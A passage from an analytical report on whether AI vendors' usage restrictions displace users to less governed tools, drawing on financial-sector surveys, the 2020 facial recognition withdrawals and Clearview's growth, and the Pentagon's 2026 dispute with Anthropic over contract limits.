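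How far this evidence on unapproved use carries over to vendors' usage terms is uncertain. A nurse who opens ChatGPT in a hospital that allows only Microsoft's assistant breaks the hospital's rule but not necessarily OpenAI's terms, while a loan officer can follow every internal rule and the bank can still breach its vendor's terms. Much of the unapproved use is also fairly mundane. In Microsoft's survey, the most common purpose was writing messages, and only about a fifth of people using unapproved tools used them for financial tasks.

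The surveys suggest that employees who use AI covertly are far more likely to open a personal account with a well-known chatbot than to download and run an open-weight model. The chatbot's vendor can still monitor that account, and promises its owner less privacy than it would promise a business, but the employer can no longer see the work.

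## Why do banks, utilities and courts choose open-weight or in-house systems?

A bank might download an open-weight model to save money, to keep customers' data on its own servers or to train it on its own loan records, even if no vendor had ever banned anything. Strict usage terms may also have driven some users away from closed models, though critics of the terms sometimes assume this of open-weight users in general. The best figures come from finance, where closed models are well ahead of open-weight ones and usage terms don't appear among firms' leading concerns.

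### Who supplies the models in finance

The broadest recent survey is the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Between October 2025 and January 2026, the Centre surveyed 203 fintechs (financial firms built around new technology), 149 traditional institutions such as banks and insurers, 146 AI vendors and 130 regulators. Participation was voluntary, so firms keen on AI were probably more likely to reply. The sample also leans towards small firms. More than a third of the financial firms had fewer than 50 employees.

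Of the financial firms, 63% used "internal workflows built on external foundation models". A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as GPT or Claude, that customers adapt to particular tasks. These firms write their own software around a model that someone else trained. JPMorgan Chase, for example, built an internal AI portal called LLM Suite, which in 2025 ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A bank may call such a system in-house, but the model developers' usage terms still apply to it.

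The table gives the share of respondents using each provider's models. Respondents could name several.

| Provider | All financial firms | Fintechs | Traditional institutions | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 76% | 85% | 64% | 48% |
| Google | 57% | 64% | 47% | 22% |
| Anthropic | 35% | 42% | 24% | 12% |
| Meta (Llama) | 20% | 20% | 20% | 17% |
| Microsoft (Phi) | 18% | 15% | 24% | 26% |
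| DeepSeek | 15% | 19% | 10% | 9% |
| None | 5% | 2% | 9% | 24% |

Llama, Phi and DeepSeek's models all have downloadable weights. Because the answers overlap, the share of financial firms using at least one of the three could be anywhere from 20% to 53%. The share running a model themselves will be lower, since a firm that uses DeepSeek's own app sends its data to DeepSeek, just as a ChatGPT user sends data to OpenAI. The Microsoft figure is also suspect. Microsoft's Phi models are small and little known outside the field, so it would be odd if a quarter of financial regulators used them. Many of them probably meant Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, which mostly runs on closed models.

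These figures give little support to Klyman's conjecture that cautious legal teams might recommend unrestricted models. Traditional institutions generally have larger legal departments than fintechs, but they were no more likely to use Llama and about half as likely to use DeepSeek, whose recent models have a permissive licence. Lawyers may have objected to DeepSeek for reasons unrelated to its licence, though, such as its Chinese ownership.

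Both Llama and DeepSeek were more popular in poorer countries. Llama's share was 24% in emerging and developing economies and 15% in advanced ones, and DeepSeek's was 18% and 11%. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance points to cost. Cost seems a better explanation than usage terms, because a vendor's published terms vary little between countries. The regional samples are small, however. DeepSeek's highest share, 21% in sub-Saharan Africa, was eight of 38 firms.

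Traditional institutions were also more likely than fintechs to run their AI on their own premises or a local cloud, by 35% to 16% in the Centre's detailed figures and 39% to 23% in its summary. The Centre suggests that this reflects older infrastructure, and possibly cost and security. A bank that already owns a data centre has a reason to use it regardless of OpenAI's usage terms.

### Most credit models aren't chatbots

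In the same survey, 54% of financial firms were at least piloting AI for credit risk and underwriting. That figure covers every kind of AI, including statistical models that lenders train on their own past loans to predict who will repay. Lenders built such models in-house long before AI developers wrote usage terms, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms don't apply to these models. Counting them as a response to the bans would greatly exaggerate how much the bans push users toward other tools.

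The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Gradient boosting, an older method that combines many small decision trees into one prediction, made up 32% of the firms' AI uses. Models based on the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, made up 10%.

Foundation models accounted for 17% of AI uses in the survey, and firms rated 12% of those as highly material, based on factors such as the number of customers affected and the importance to business decisions. This means only about 2% of all AI uses in the survey were highly material uses of foundation models. The bans on automated credit decisions that OpenAI and Google had in 2024 therefore can't have displaced a large share of British financial firms' existing AI work, but they may have helped keep that 2% low by discouraging new work.

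A similar ban would affect far more systems today. Generative AI made up 56% of reported systems in the survey's next edition, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

### British firms are buying more from vendors

The Bank of England published that edition, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October. DIGIT reports that 196 firms replied and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire. Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. Among the most material systems, their share rose from 35% in 2024 to 53%.

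The in-house share of AI systems fell, and the drop was largest among systems where mistakes matter most. If strict terms were driving British banks to build their own systems on a large scale, that share should have risen. But the regulators caution against direct comparisons between years because the respondents and the questions changed. Participation was also voluntary again (Berchem, 2026, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*). The totals depend heavily on a few large firms, and the ten with the most systems accounted for 43% of all systems (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

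The number of in-house systems can also rise while their share falls. Suppose British firms had 100 highly material systems in 2024, of which 65 were in-house. At the 2026 share of 47%, the number of in-house systems would have grown if the total had passed 138. Wraight reports that the total did rise but doesn't say by how much.

Buying from a vendor can still mean using an open-weight model, because a software company can sell a bank a product built on Llama. The bank's own engineers can also build a system that relies on Claude, which is a closed model. The trend is evidence against a general retreat into in-house systems, but it is little evidence either way about the use of open-weight models.

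Firms had good reason to prefer their own systems, which they understood much better, but they kept buying from suppliers too. In the 2026 survey, 77% reported deep knowledge of the AI they had developed internally, compared with 24% for AI from suppliers. For supplier AI, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and contracts.

Staffing probably explains much of why financial firms buy AI systems instead of running their own models. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, 41% of financial firms named AI talent as an obstacle, more than named any other. Among firms with fewer than 50 employees that reported their staffing, 86% had five or fewer people dedicated to AI, and 38% had one. A firm with one AI specialist will struggle to install, test and repair its own model. Buying is also fairly quick, since two-thirds of vendors said their clients went from procurement to deployment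 within six months.

### Courts, police and utilities

Surveys of courts usually cover whether people use AI, so they reveal little about whose model people use or why. A 2024 UNESCO survey of 563 judges, prosecutors and other legal professionals in 96 countries found that 44% had used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or offered training. In a 2025 survey of American state courts by the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute, 17% of respondents said their court used generative AI, and most said their court didn't allow staff to use it. The institute's parent company sells AI to lawyers and courts, so it has an interest in portraying them as slow to adopt it.

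For staff in those American courts, the court's own ban matters more than a vendor's terms. When courts do approve a tool, it may be a closed one. Judges in England and Wales, for example, have had Microsoft's Copilot Chat on their official devices since 2025.

For police, official inventories contain more information about who built a system than about which model it uses. The US government's 2024 inventory listed over 1,700 AI uses across federal agencies and recorded whether each agency had developed the system in-house, under contract or both. As with the British financial firms, this information doesn't show whether a vendor could monitor the use. The inventory also leaves out the state and local forces that do most American policing.

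Police forces have used different kinds of AI. Draft One, a product that turns body-camera audio into draft police reports, used an OpenAI model when the camera maker Axon launched it in 2024, so forces that bought it were using a closed model through a supplier. Durham Constabulary, in northern England, worked with Cambridge University on HART, a tool that predicted whether people in custody would reoffend. HART was a conventional statistical model trained on the force's own records. It went into use years before ChatGPT existed, so the force can't have built it to avoid a chatbot maker's rules.

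Official business statistics cover utilities, but they too mostly measure whether firms use AI at all. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, reports AI use among electricity, gas and water companies as a group. A water company that drafts letters with ChatGPT counts the same in that figure as one that lets a model adjust its pumps.

At the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, the utility PG&E installed a generative AI system on site to help staff search the plant's documents. Those documents are sensitive, which is an obvious reason to keep the system there. By contrast, PJM, which runs the largest power grid in the United States, announced in 2025 that it would work with Google on AI tools for planning new connections. Neither project uses a language model to control equipment, so neither shows how a utility would respond to a ban on using AI to operate infrastructure.

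### Why surveys of open models disagree

General business surveys put the use of open models at between about 10% and 90%. A 2025 Linux Foundation report commissioned by Meta, which publishes Llama, found that 89% of organisations using AI used some open-source AI. In Nvidia's survey of the financial industry, published in 2026, over 80% of respondents said open-source models and software were important to their AI strategy. Nvidia sells the hardware that firms need to run such models themselves. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that open models accounted for 11% of companies' language-model work in 2025, down from 19% a year earlier. Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, which sells closed models.

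Each figure suits its sponsor's interests, but they could all be accurate because they measure different things. A bank that uses Llama for one of its 50 AI projects would count as a Llama user in a survey of firms, even though Llama handles only 2% of its projects. "Open-source AI" can also include free programming tools that the bank uses to build software around a closed model.

A model's share of spending can also differ from its share of usage. Developers measure usage in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. If the bank sends equal numbers of tokens to a closed model and to an open-weight one that costs a tenth as much, the open-weight model gets half of the tokens but only 9% of the spending. This is one reason open-weight models have a larger share on OpenRouter, a marketplace that counts tokens, than in Menlo's spending estimates. Models running on a bank's own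 servers matter most to the displacement argument, but neither measure includes them because the bank pays no per-token bill and doesn't report its usage.

Estimates of AI adoption can depend as much on which firms answer a survey as on what it measures. The British government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an official survey from early 2025 in which 21% of financial and real estate firms had adopted AI. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey of regulated financial firms, the figure was 75%.

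Surveys of AI agents differ just as widely, so a difference between two of them does not establish a trend. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 52% of financial firms were at least piloting agents, and cited Nvidia's finding that 21% had deployed them. In the Bank of England's 2026 survey, 80% of the firms that completed the full questionnaire had deployed them.

### Does anyone cite usage terms?

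After AI talent, the obstacles financial firms named most often in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey were data quality (40%), money (29%) and infrastructure (28%). Fewer (23%) named the legal and regulatory environment. These are obstacles to using any AI, so they don't directly explain why a firm would choose one type of model over another.

In its 2026 survey, the Bank of England asked firms what holds them back from using suppliers' AI. The most common major constraint was information security and operational resilience, at 40%, followed by limited transparency, at 34%. Both are reasons for a firm to prefer a system it runs itself, but neither concerns vendors' restrictions on use.

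In the Cambridge survey, 36% of financial firms selected "Legal, contractual & IP risk", the risk category closest to usage terms. This could include worries about breaching a usage policy, but also about copyright claims or disputes over who pays when a model makes a mistake. The same share selected a category that combined dependence on vendors with dependence on open-source infrastructure, so we can't tell which of the two worried them.

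Two surveys outside finance covered more directly why organisations choose open models, and usage terms weren't among the main reasons in either. In March 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz reported that business leaders valued control over their data and the ability to customise a model more than low cost. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey and the Mozilla Foundation, 60% of technology leaders and developers said that open-source AI was cheaper to implement than proprietary tools, while 48% said that proprietary tools delivered value faster. McKinsey earns fees from helping companies install AI, and Mozilla campaigns for open software.

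These survey answers are weak evidence that usage terms don't matter. People tend to choose from the answers a survey offers, and an executive who ticks "control" might mean control over data or freedom from a vendor's rules. The respondent may never have read the usage policy. A firm that had moved a forbidden use elsewhere would also have little reason to say so.

Usage terms mattered in the cases of the Dean Phillips chatbot and Unit 8200, but those involved a political campaign and a military intelligence agency, not a bank, utility or court.

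Financial firms may seldom mention usage terms because the current terms require little that they don't already do. DIGIT reports that, of the firms that completed the Bank of England's full 2026 questionnaire, 80% used agents to support decisions but only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. Even including plans for the next year, no more than 9% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, make payments or execute trades. A lender whose staff already review each loan decision can meet most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's conditions with little extra work, so it has little reason to stop using their models.

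Fear of losing access is harder to separate from usage terms, because a vendor can cut off a customer for breaking them. But a vendor can also raise its prices, retire a model or have an outage. Wraight reports that 40% of firms rate critical dependence on suppliers as a high or severe concern now, and 63% expect it to be one within three years. A bank whose uses are all allowed might still keep a downloaded model as a backup in case it loses access, and its use of open-weight models would then grow without any displacement.

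### What would show displacement

Open-weight use can grow for reasons other than vendor bans. Suppose 10 out of 100 lenders use an open-weight model one year and 20 do the next. Some of the ten new users may be trying AI for the first time. Others may have added the model to a closed one they still use, or switched because it was cheaper. A lender adds to *d*, the displaced share in the break-even formula, only if it moved a use to the open-weight model because its vendor forbade that use. The growth alone doesn't show how many of the ten did so.

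Displacement can also occur while the overall share of open-weight models falls, because a few police forces might leave closed models just as thousands of companies sign up for them. The police forces' departure would barely change a national average, even though they may be the users who lose the most oversight.

Researchers could get better evidence by following the same organisations before and after a vendor changed its terms. They would list each organisation's AI uses, noting the model behind each one and whether the new terms forbade it. Later they would check which forbidden uses had stopped, which continued secretly and which had moved to another tool. They would also need a comparison group that the change didn't affect, as in the study of payday loan bans, because a price cut or a better model could cause switching at the same time.

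The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance was surveying firms when OpenAI's October 2025 policy took effect, but it surveyed them only once, so its data can't show whether any of them reacted. The Bank of England repeats its surveys, but they cover broad categories of AI, and each edition has a different set of respondents.

OpenAI's approval requirement for law enforcement, introduced in November 2026, could provide a better test. Researchers could compare police departments that were using OpenAI's models in October with other departments in the same cities, such as planning or housing, by checking their purchasing records a year later. American public records laws would make some of this possible. Researchers would have to exclude departments that already had OpenAI's permission. They would also need to interview staff or inspect the department's software, because a free model downloaded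 onto a detective's computer might not appear in purchasing records.

A second test is whether lenders that had moved to open-weight models returned to OpenAI once its terms explicitly allowed credit decisions with human review. If many returned, that would be good evidence that the old bans had driven them away. A lack of returns would be harder to interpret, because a lender that had spent a year building software around its own model might keep using it even if a ban had been the only reason it left.

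## What happened after large vendors stopped selling facial recognition to police?

In June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft ended or paused sales of facial recognition to American police within four days. The software compares a photograph of an unknown person with a collection of known faces and lists the most likely matches. The decisions came during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, and after tests had shown that many systems were less accurate for some demographic groups than for others. Police could still buy from other vendors, including Clearview AI, a start-up that had copied billions of photographs from public websites.

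The withdrawals probably explain little of Clearview's substantial growth since then, because the three companies had few police customers to lose. That growth is therefore probably weaker evidence against vendor bans than it first appears.

### What each company promised

IBM's withdrawal was the broadest. In a letter to members of Congress on 8 June, IBM (2020) wrote that it no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition or analysis software to police or anyone else. The phrase did not rule out specialised products, and IBM planned to keep supporting existing clients, according to ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*, which cites Axios.

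On 10 June 2020, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its image-analysis service. Organisations such as Thorn and Marinus Analytics could keep using it to find trafficking victims and missing children. Amazon made the moratorium indefinite in May 2021.

Amazon's contract is much narrower than its announcement, which read like a complete ban on police use. The current terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, bar "police departments" from using the face-comparison feature "in connection with criminal investigations", and they exempt searches for missing persons. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* traced the criminal-investigations limit to an archived copy of the terms from 26 June 2020. A copy from two days earlier didn't mention the moratorium.

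The narrow wording mattered in January 2024, when the news site FedScoop found Rekognition in the Justice Department's inventory of AI uses. The FBI planned to use it to find images containing nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information". Amazon replied that Rekognition has many features unrelated to faces and that nothing in the inventory showed a violation. The FBI wouldn't tell Computer Weekly whether it could use the face features.

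The FBI may not be breaking the terms even if it does compare faces. AWS has separate conditions for "law enforcement agencies" that use face comparison in criminal investigations, and it links to an FBI statement as an example of the public disclosure it requires. Those conditions would have little purpose if the moratorium covered every such agency. The terms most likely bar a city police department from comparing faces in a criminal case but let a federal agency do so with safeguards. Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition* reports that Amazon has also denied a former employee's claim that it broke the moratorium by selling Rekognition to British police.

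On 11 June, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the company did not currently supply facial recognition to US police departments and would not sell it to them until a national law governed the technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). The promise therefore ended no existing sales. Smith also made an early version of the displacement argument, warning that the country might be no better off if all the "responsible companies" ceded the market to those "not prepared to make a stand". He asked Congress to act.

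### Who was supplying the police

The three companies were never the main suppliers. CNN's *Tech companies are still helping police scan your face* quotes an analyst at the research firm Gartner who called them innovators but "not very significant players." Gartner counted more than 80 vendors worldwide in 2019. Clearview, the Japanese companies NEC and Ayonix, Germany's Cognitec and Australia's iOmniscient all said they would keep working with American police.

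Amazon had sold Rekognition to police in Oregon and Florida since at least November 2016, according to Privacy SOS, but it was unclear how many agencies used it (Khalili, *Amazon forbids police from using its facial recognition tech*). Law enforcement agencies had 2,400 active Clearview accounts in June 2020, some of them free trials, according to Biometric Update's *U.S. law enforcement face biometrics market carries on despite splashy announcements*.

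The displaced share, *d*, is impossible to calculate because Microsoft had no police uses to displace and nobody outside Amazon knows how many Amazon had.

Rekognition customers supply their own photographs, such as mugshots, while Clearview supplies the photographs as well as the software. A department that lost Rekognition and wanted to keep searching its own mugshots would therefore more naturally have turned to NEC or Cognitec than to Clearview. Police from Texas to Virginia had already bought software that used NEC's algorithms.

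### Clearview's growth

Most of the figures on Clearview come from the company, and it has published different measures at different times.

The New York Times reported in January 2020 that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had access to Clearview AI's database. By February 2022 the company claimed 3,100 customers, but its chief executive told Reuters that many were on trials, according to The Star's *Facial recognition company Clearview AI seeks first big deals, discloses research chief* (2022). In March 2023, the BBC's *Clearview AI used nearly 1m times by US police* gave the first count of searches.

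In 2024 the reported count of police searches on Clearview AI reached 2 million. Smalley's *Law enforcement searches of Clearview AI facial recognition doubled in past year* presents this as the number of searches in a year, but Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*, which reported the figure first, compares it with the 1 million reported in 2023. That 1 million was a running total, so the 2 million probably is too. If so, police ran about as many searches in a little over a year as in all of Clearview's earlier history.

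| Date | Customers | Searches | Images in database |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Over 600 agencies | Not published | 3 billion |
| June 2020 | 2,400 police accounts, some on trial | Not published | Not published |
| February 2022 | 3,100, many on trial | Not published | Not published |
| March 2023 | Not published | Nearly 1 million in total | 30 billion |
| 2024 | Not published | 2 million, probably in total | 50 billion |
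| 2026 | Not published | Not published | Over 70 billion |

There seems to be no newer public total for Clearview's customers or searches, but the company has kept expanding. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI*, a running list of news about the company, reports a renewed contract with US Army special forces in February 2026 and use by the Bureau of Indian Affairs. In December 2025, Dallas police were considering using Clearview for lesser crimes such as trespassing and package theft.

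### Did the withdrawals help Clearview?

The timing suggests that the vendors' withdrawals didn't help Clearview much. Clearview went from over 600 agencies to 2,400 accounts in the five months before the withdrawals, then grew only about 29% in the next 20 months. The comparison is rough because agencies, accounts and customers aren't the same thing, but Clearview was already spreading fast before IBM wrote to Congress. For example, the police at Nashville's airport began using it in May 2020, according to Pipitone's *BNA Police Have Used Clearview AI Facial Recognition Since 2020*.

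Federal agencies had also adopted it early. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, found that 20 of the 42 agencies it surveyed used facial recognition. The GAO (2021) looked at agencies' use of outside systems up to March 2020. Ten agencies had used Clearview and five had used its competitor Vigilant, according to the privacy group EPIC (2021).

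If the withdrawal of three large vendors left Clearview a large market, the company was slow to benefit. Lawyers who negotiated a settlement with Clearview wrote that its government contracts "had dried up during the litigation", according to Biometric Update's *US biometric data privacy lawsuit against Clearview concludes after 5 years*. They had a reason to stress Clearview's financial trouble, because they were defending a deal that paid their clients no immediate cash. But Clearview's new co-chief executive also described the previous four years as "very difficult on the federal side", as Biometric Update's *Clearview AI targets US federal govt facial recognition contracts with new co-CEOs* reported in early 2025. The company then had $16 million in annual recurring revenue and was not profitable.

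Other factors explain Clearview's growth better than the large vendors' withdrawal does. Clearview gave free trials directly to individual officers, and its database became more useful as it grew from 3 billion images to over 70 billion. The company also focused on governments after a 2022 settlement barred it from most private sales.

The withdrawals could still have helped Clearview in a way these figures don't capture. If Amazon had kept selling, it might have won many of the departments that first bought facial recognition in 2023 or 2024. The less governed tool would then have gained from Amazon's withdrawal without any department switching vendors. This was essentially Smith's worry, and the evidence doesn't rule it out. The protests make the effect of the withdrawals harder to isolate, because they led to both the withdrawals and city bans, and the bans reduced demand for every vendor's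 product.

### The FBI and the organisations Amazon exempted

A later audit, GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023), covers the period before and after the withdrawals. Seven law enforcement agencies used four outside services between October 2019 and March 2022. Six reported about 63,000 searches, an average of 69 a day, which the GAO calls an undercount. The FBI made over half, with about 15,000 on Clearview and 20,000 on Thorn, according to Boing Boing's *95% of FBI agents aren't trained on facial recognition tech* (2023). The FBI also used Marinus Analytics in trafficking investigations, but neither the FBI nor Marinus counted those searches.

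Thorn and Marinus were among the organisations Amazon named as exempt from its moratorium because they used Rekognition to help victims. The audit doesn't establish whose software processed the FBI's searches. But if it was Rekognition, the FBI was using Amazon's technology through an intermediary, for a purpose Amazon had approved. It would therefore be a mistake to count all 63,000 searches as a move to less scrupulous vendors.

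### City bans

By 2024, 21 cities or counties and the state of Vermont had banned police use of facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*, which summarises a Washington Post investigation. These bans cover every vendor's products, whereas one vendor's refusal to sell leaves police free to buy from a competitor.

The Post found that police in some of these cities had asked neighbouring forces to run facial recognition searches for them. San Francisco police did so at least five times after the city's 2019 ban and got no matches. Police in Austin, Texas, made 13 requests to police in the nearby suburb of Leander, and some led to arrests. Austin bars its employees even from using information obtained through facial recognition, with certain exceptions. A Leander officer ran several of the searches on Clearview and emailed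 most of the results to Austin. Clearview forbids customers to share access to their accounts, but that rule did not prevent an officer from sharing the results.

These requests show that officers evaded the bans, but there were very few of them. In Miami, which had no ban, police used Clearview about 450 times in one year, according to Biometric Update's *Miami police use Clearview's facial recognition in shoplifting investigations*. Austin has roughly twice Miami's population. If its police would have made 450 searches a year without the ban, the 13 recorded requests equal about 3% of that yearly total. By the simple break-even formula, each outsourced search would have to do more than 30 times the harm of an ordinary one to cancel the ban's benefit.

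That calculation has several weaknesses. Nobody knows how often Austin's police would have searched without the ban, and the formula leaves out any crimes that the ban left unsolved. Officers probably also save outsourced requests for serious cases, so those searches may lead to arrests more often than routine ones. The biggest weakness is that the Post could count only requests that left a record. San Francisco's former district attorney, Chesa Boudin, told the Post that police "are using it but not saying they are using it". If reporters found only one in ten of Austin's requests, the share would rise from 3% to 29%.

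Even so, the bans seem to have stopped far more searches than they moved to other police forces. San Francisco's five failed requests don't show that its ban was useless. But the bans are weak evidence about AI usage terms, because asking another force to run a search is harder than switching vendors.

The Los Angeles Police Department barred commercial facial recognition systems from outside vendors in November 2020, after its officers had used Clearview at least 475 times since 2019, according to EPIC's *LAPD Bans Use of Clearview AI Facial Recognition* (2020). The department kept a county system that searches photographs taken when people are booked into jail. Any search that moved from Clearview to the county system used a much smaller collection of faces controlled by a public body, so displacement in that case may well have reduced harm.

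ACLU's *Signed Settlement Agreement* of May 2022 bars Clearview from giving state or local agencies in Illinois access, paid or free, for five years. Police there may still buy from other vendors. Researchers could study the effect of losing one vendor by comparing what departments in Illinois and in neighbouring states bought before and after the settlement, but no such study seems to exist.

### How well governed were the alternatives?

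Some of the vendors that kept selling to police had a better public record on accuracy than two of those that stopped. As of June 2020, IBM and Amazon had never submitted an algorithm to the facial recognition tests run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory. Microsoft, which also stopped selling to police, had scored near the top in 2018. NEC, which kept selling, had one of the most accurate algorithms, and one version showed no detectable demographic bias. A police department that replaced Amazon's Rekognition with NEC's software would have gained a product with independent test results.

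Good test results didn't prevent wrongful arrests. The first known American case, in Detroit, came before the withdrawals and involved a state police system that combined two algorithms, one of them NEC's. By 2024 the Washington Post had found at least seven wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition, six of them of Black people. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the number at over a dozen in June 2026. The Florida man had told police he was more than 300 miles away at the time of the crime.

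A dozen wrongful arrests is a small number compared with millions of searches, but the true number is probably higher, because prosecutors in many places don't have to tell defendants that police used facial recognition. There is also no sign that these departments had switched from Amazon or IBM. The cases show how police can misuse the remaining tools, but they don't show that the withdrawals led to more arrests of innocent people.

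Clearview compares worst on the source of its images, which are photographs from social media and other public sites. Its software turns them into numerical descriptions of faces. *In re Clearview AI* (Hamilton, 2026), a federal appeals court opinion, explains that a search returns links to the pages where a person appears, which can reveal their relationships, politics and religion. A search of mugshots reveals much less, and only about people whom police have already booked. Officers can abuse Clearview's wider reach. One in Evansville, Indiana, resigned under pressure in 2024 after officials found he had used Clearview for personal reasons.

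Outside pressure has made Clearview somewhat better governed. Its 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) permanently bars it from giving most private companies access to its database, according to the ACLU. Clearview also agreed to stop offering officers free trials without their employers' knowledge, according to the ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies*. Those trials had made it hard for agencies to know who was using the product, CyberScoop reported.

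The courts have done less about how police use Clearview. A settlement in a separate class action would have given people whose faces are in the database a 23% stake in the company, with no new limits on its business. The appeals court threw out the settlement in July 2026, but only because nobody had separately represented the people who would get least. It found nothing inherently wrong with the lack of new limits. In Britain, Clearview is still fighting a fine and an order to delete data, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026).

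The terms AWS drafted for law enforcement in early 2020, before the moratorium, show what police might have agreed to if Amazon had kept selling to them. The terms require a trained person to examine the evidence independently before taking action that could affect someone's civil liberties. The agency must train its staff and publish a description of how it uses facial recognition. It also needs independent authorisation, such as a warrant, for sustained surveillance of a particular person, except in emergencies.

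Federal agencies' use of other services fell well short of this standard. All seven agencies in the GAO's 2023 audit began using the services without requiring training, and only 10 of the 196 FBI staff who had used Clearview had completed any. The moratorium therefore removed an option for city police that was, on paper, more governed. How much protection that option would have given is uncertain, because Amazon would have had the usual difficulty checking whether a detective had examined a match.

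The GAO's audit seems to have done some of what Amazon's conditions were meant to do. The FBI made training mandatory in December 2023, and in June 2024 the investigative branch of Immigration and Customs Enforcement began limiting Clearview accounts to trained staff. The Justice Department still hadn't resolved some of the privacy failings by January 2026. Local police, whom the audit didn't cover, faced no similar pressure.

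### Microsoft's ban on facial recognition through Azure OpenAI

Microsoft later added a similar restriction to the terms of Azure OpenAI, its service hosting OpenAI's models. By 2024 the terms barred US police from using the service for facial recognition, Biometric Update reported. The ban covers only that use, so police can still use the models to draft reports or summarise documents.

No published evidence shows that Microsoft's rule has stopped a police department from doing anything or pushed one to another tool. The rule may have affected almost no one, because police who want to match a face against millions of others can buy software built for that purpose and have little reason to use a general-purpose language model. As in 2020, Microsoft gave up a market in which it seems to have had few or no customers.

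Microsoft's rule could matter more as vendors combine face searches with AI agents. In September 2026, Biometric Update described a Clearview prototype that could follow a face search with automated research on the person identified. The rule might prevent a vendor from using Azure OpenAI to do that research for American police, but the vendor could run an open-weight language model on its own servers instead.

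## What happened when the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits?

The companies that stopped selling facial recognition to police had few police customers to lose. Anthropic had much more to lose in early 2026, when it refused to let the US military use Claude for two purposes. The Pentagon had already built Claude into its classified systems. By September it had moved about 90% of that work to other vendors, apparently mostly to closed models with looser terms.

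### The contract and its two limits

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The companies were to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), which describes contract papers obtained through a lawsuit.

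American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military work were already looser than its public ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, the analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which roughly means weapons that select and attack targets without a person deciding.

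These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see the military's prompts or the risk scores that the military version of Claude recorded for them. According to The Intercept, when Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether Claude had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know.

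### The demand for all lawful uses

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil, the military's platform for everyday AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two. From December, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

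The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. The judge in San Francisco later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

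Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain risk designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. He made the designation formal in early March under two laws. One of them defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) notes that the government typically reserves the label for foreign adversaries.

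The talks still hadn't quite ended. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing "we are very close here".

### Should a vendor have a veto?

The Pentagon's main argument was about who makes decisions on military operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. A commander would understandably object to that. However, the judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond the usage terms.

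Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that a company may decline the Pentagon's business but can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Some critics of military AI have a related worry. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told The Intercept (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026) that private companies were gaining power over wartime decisions that belong to states.

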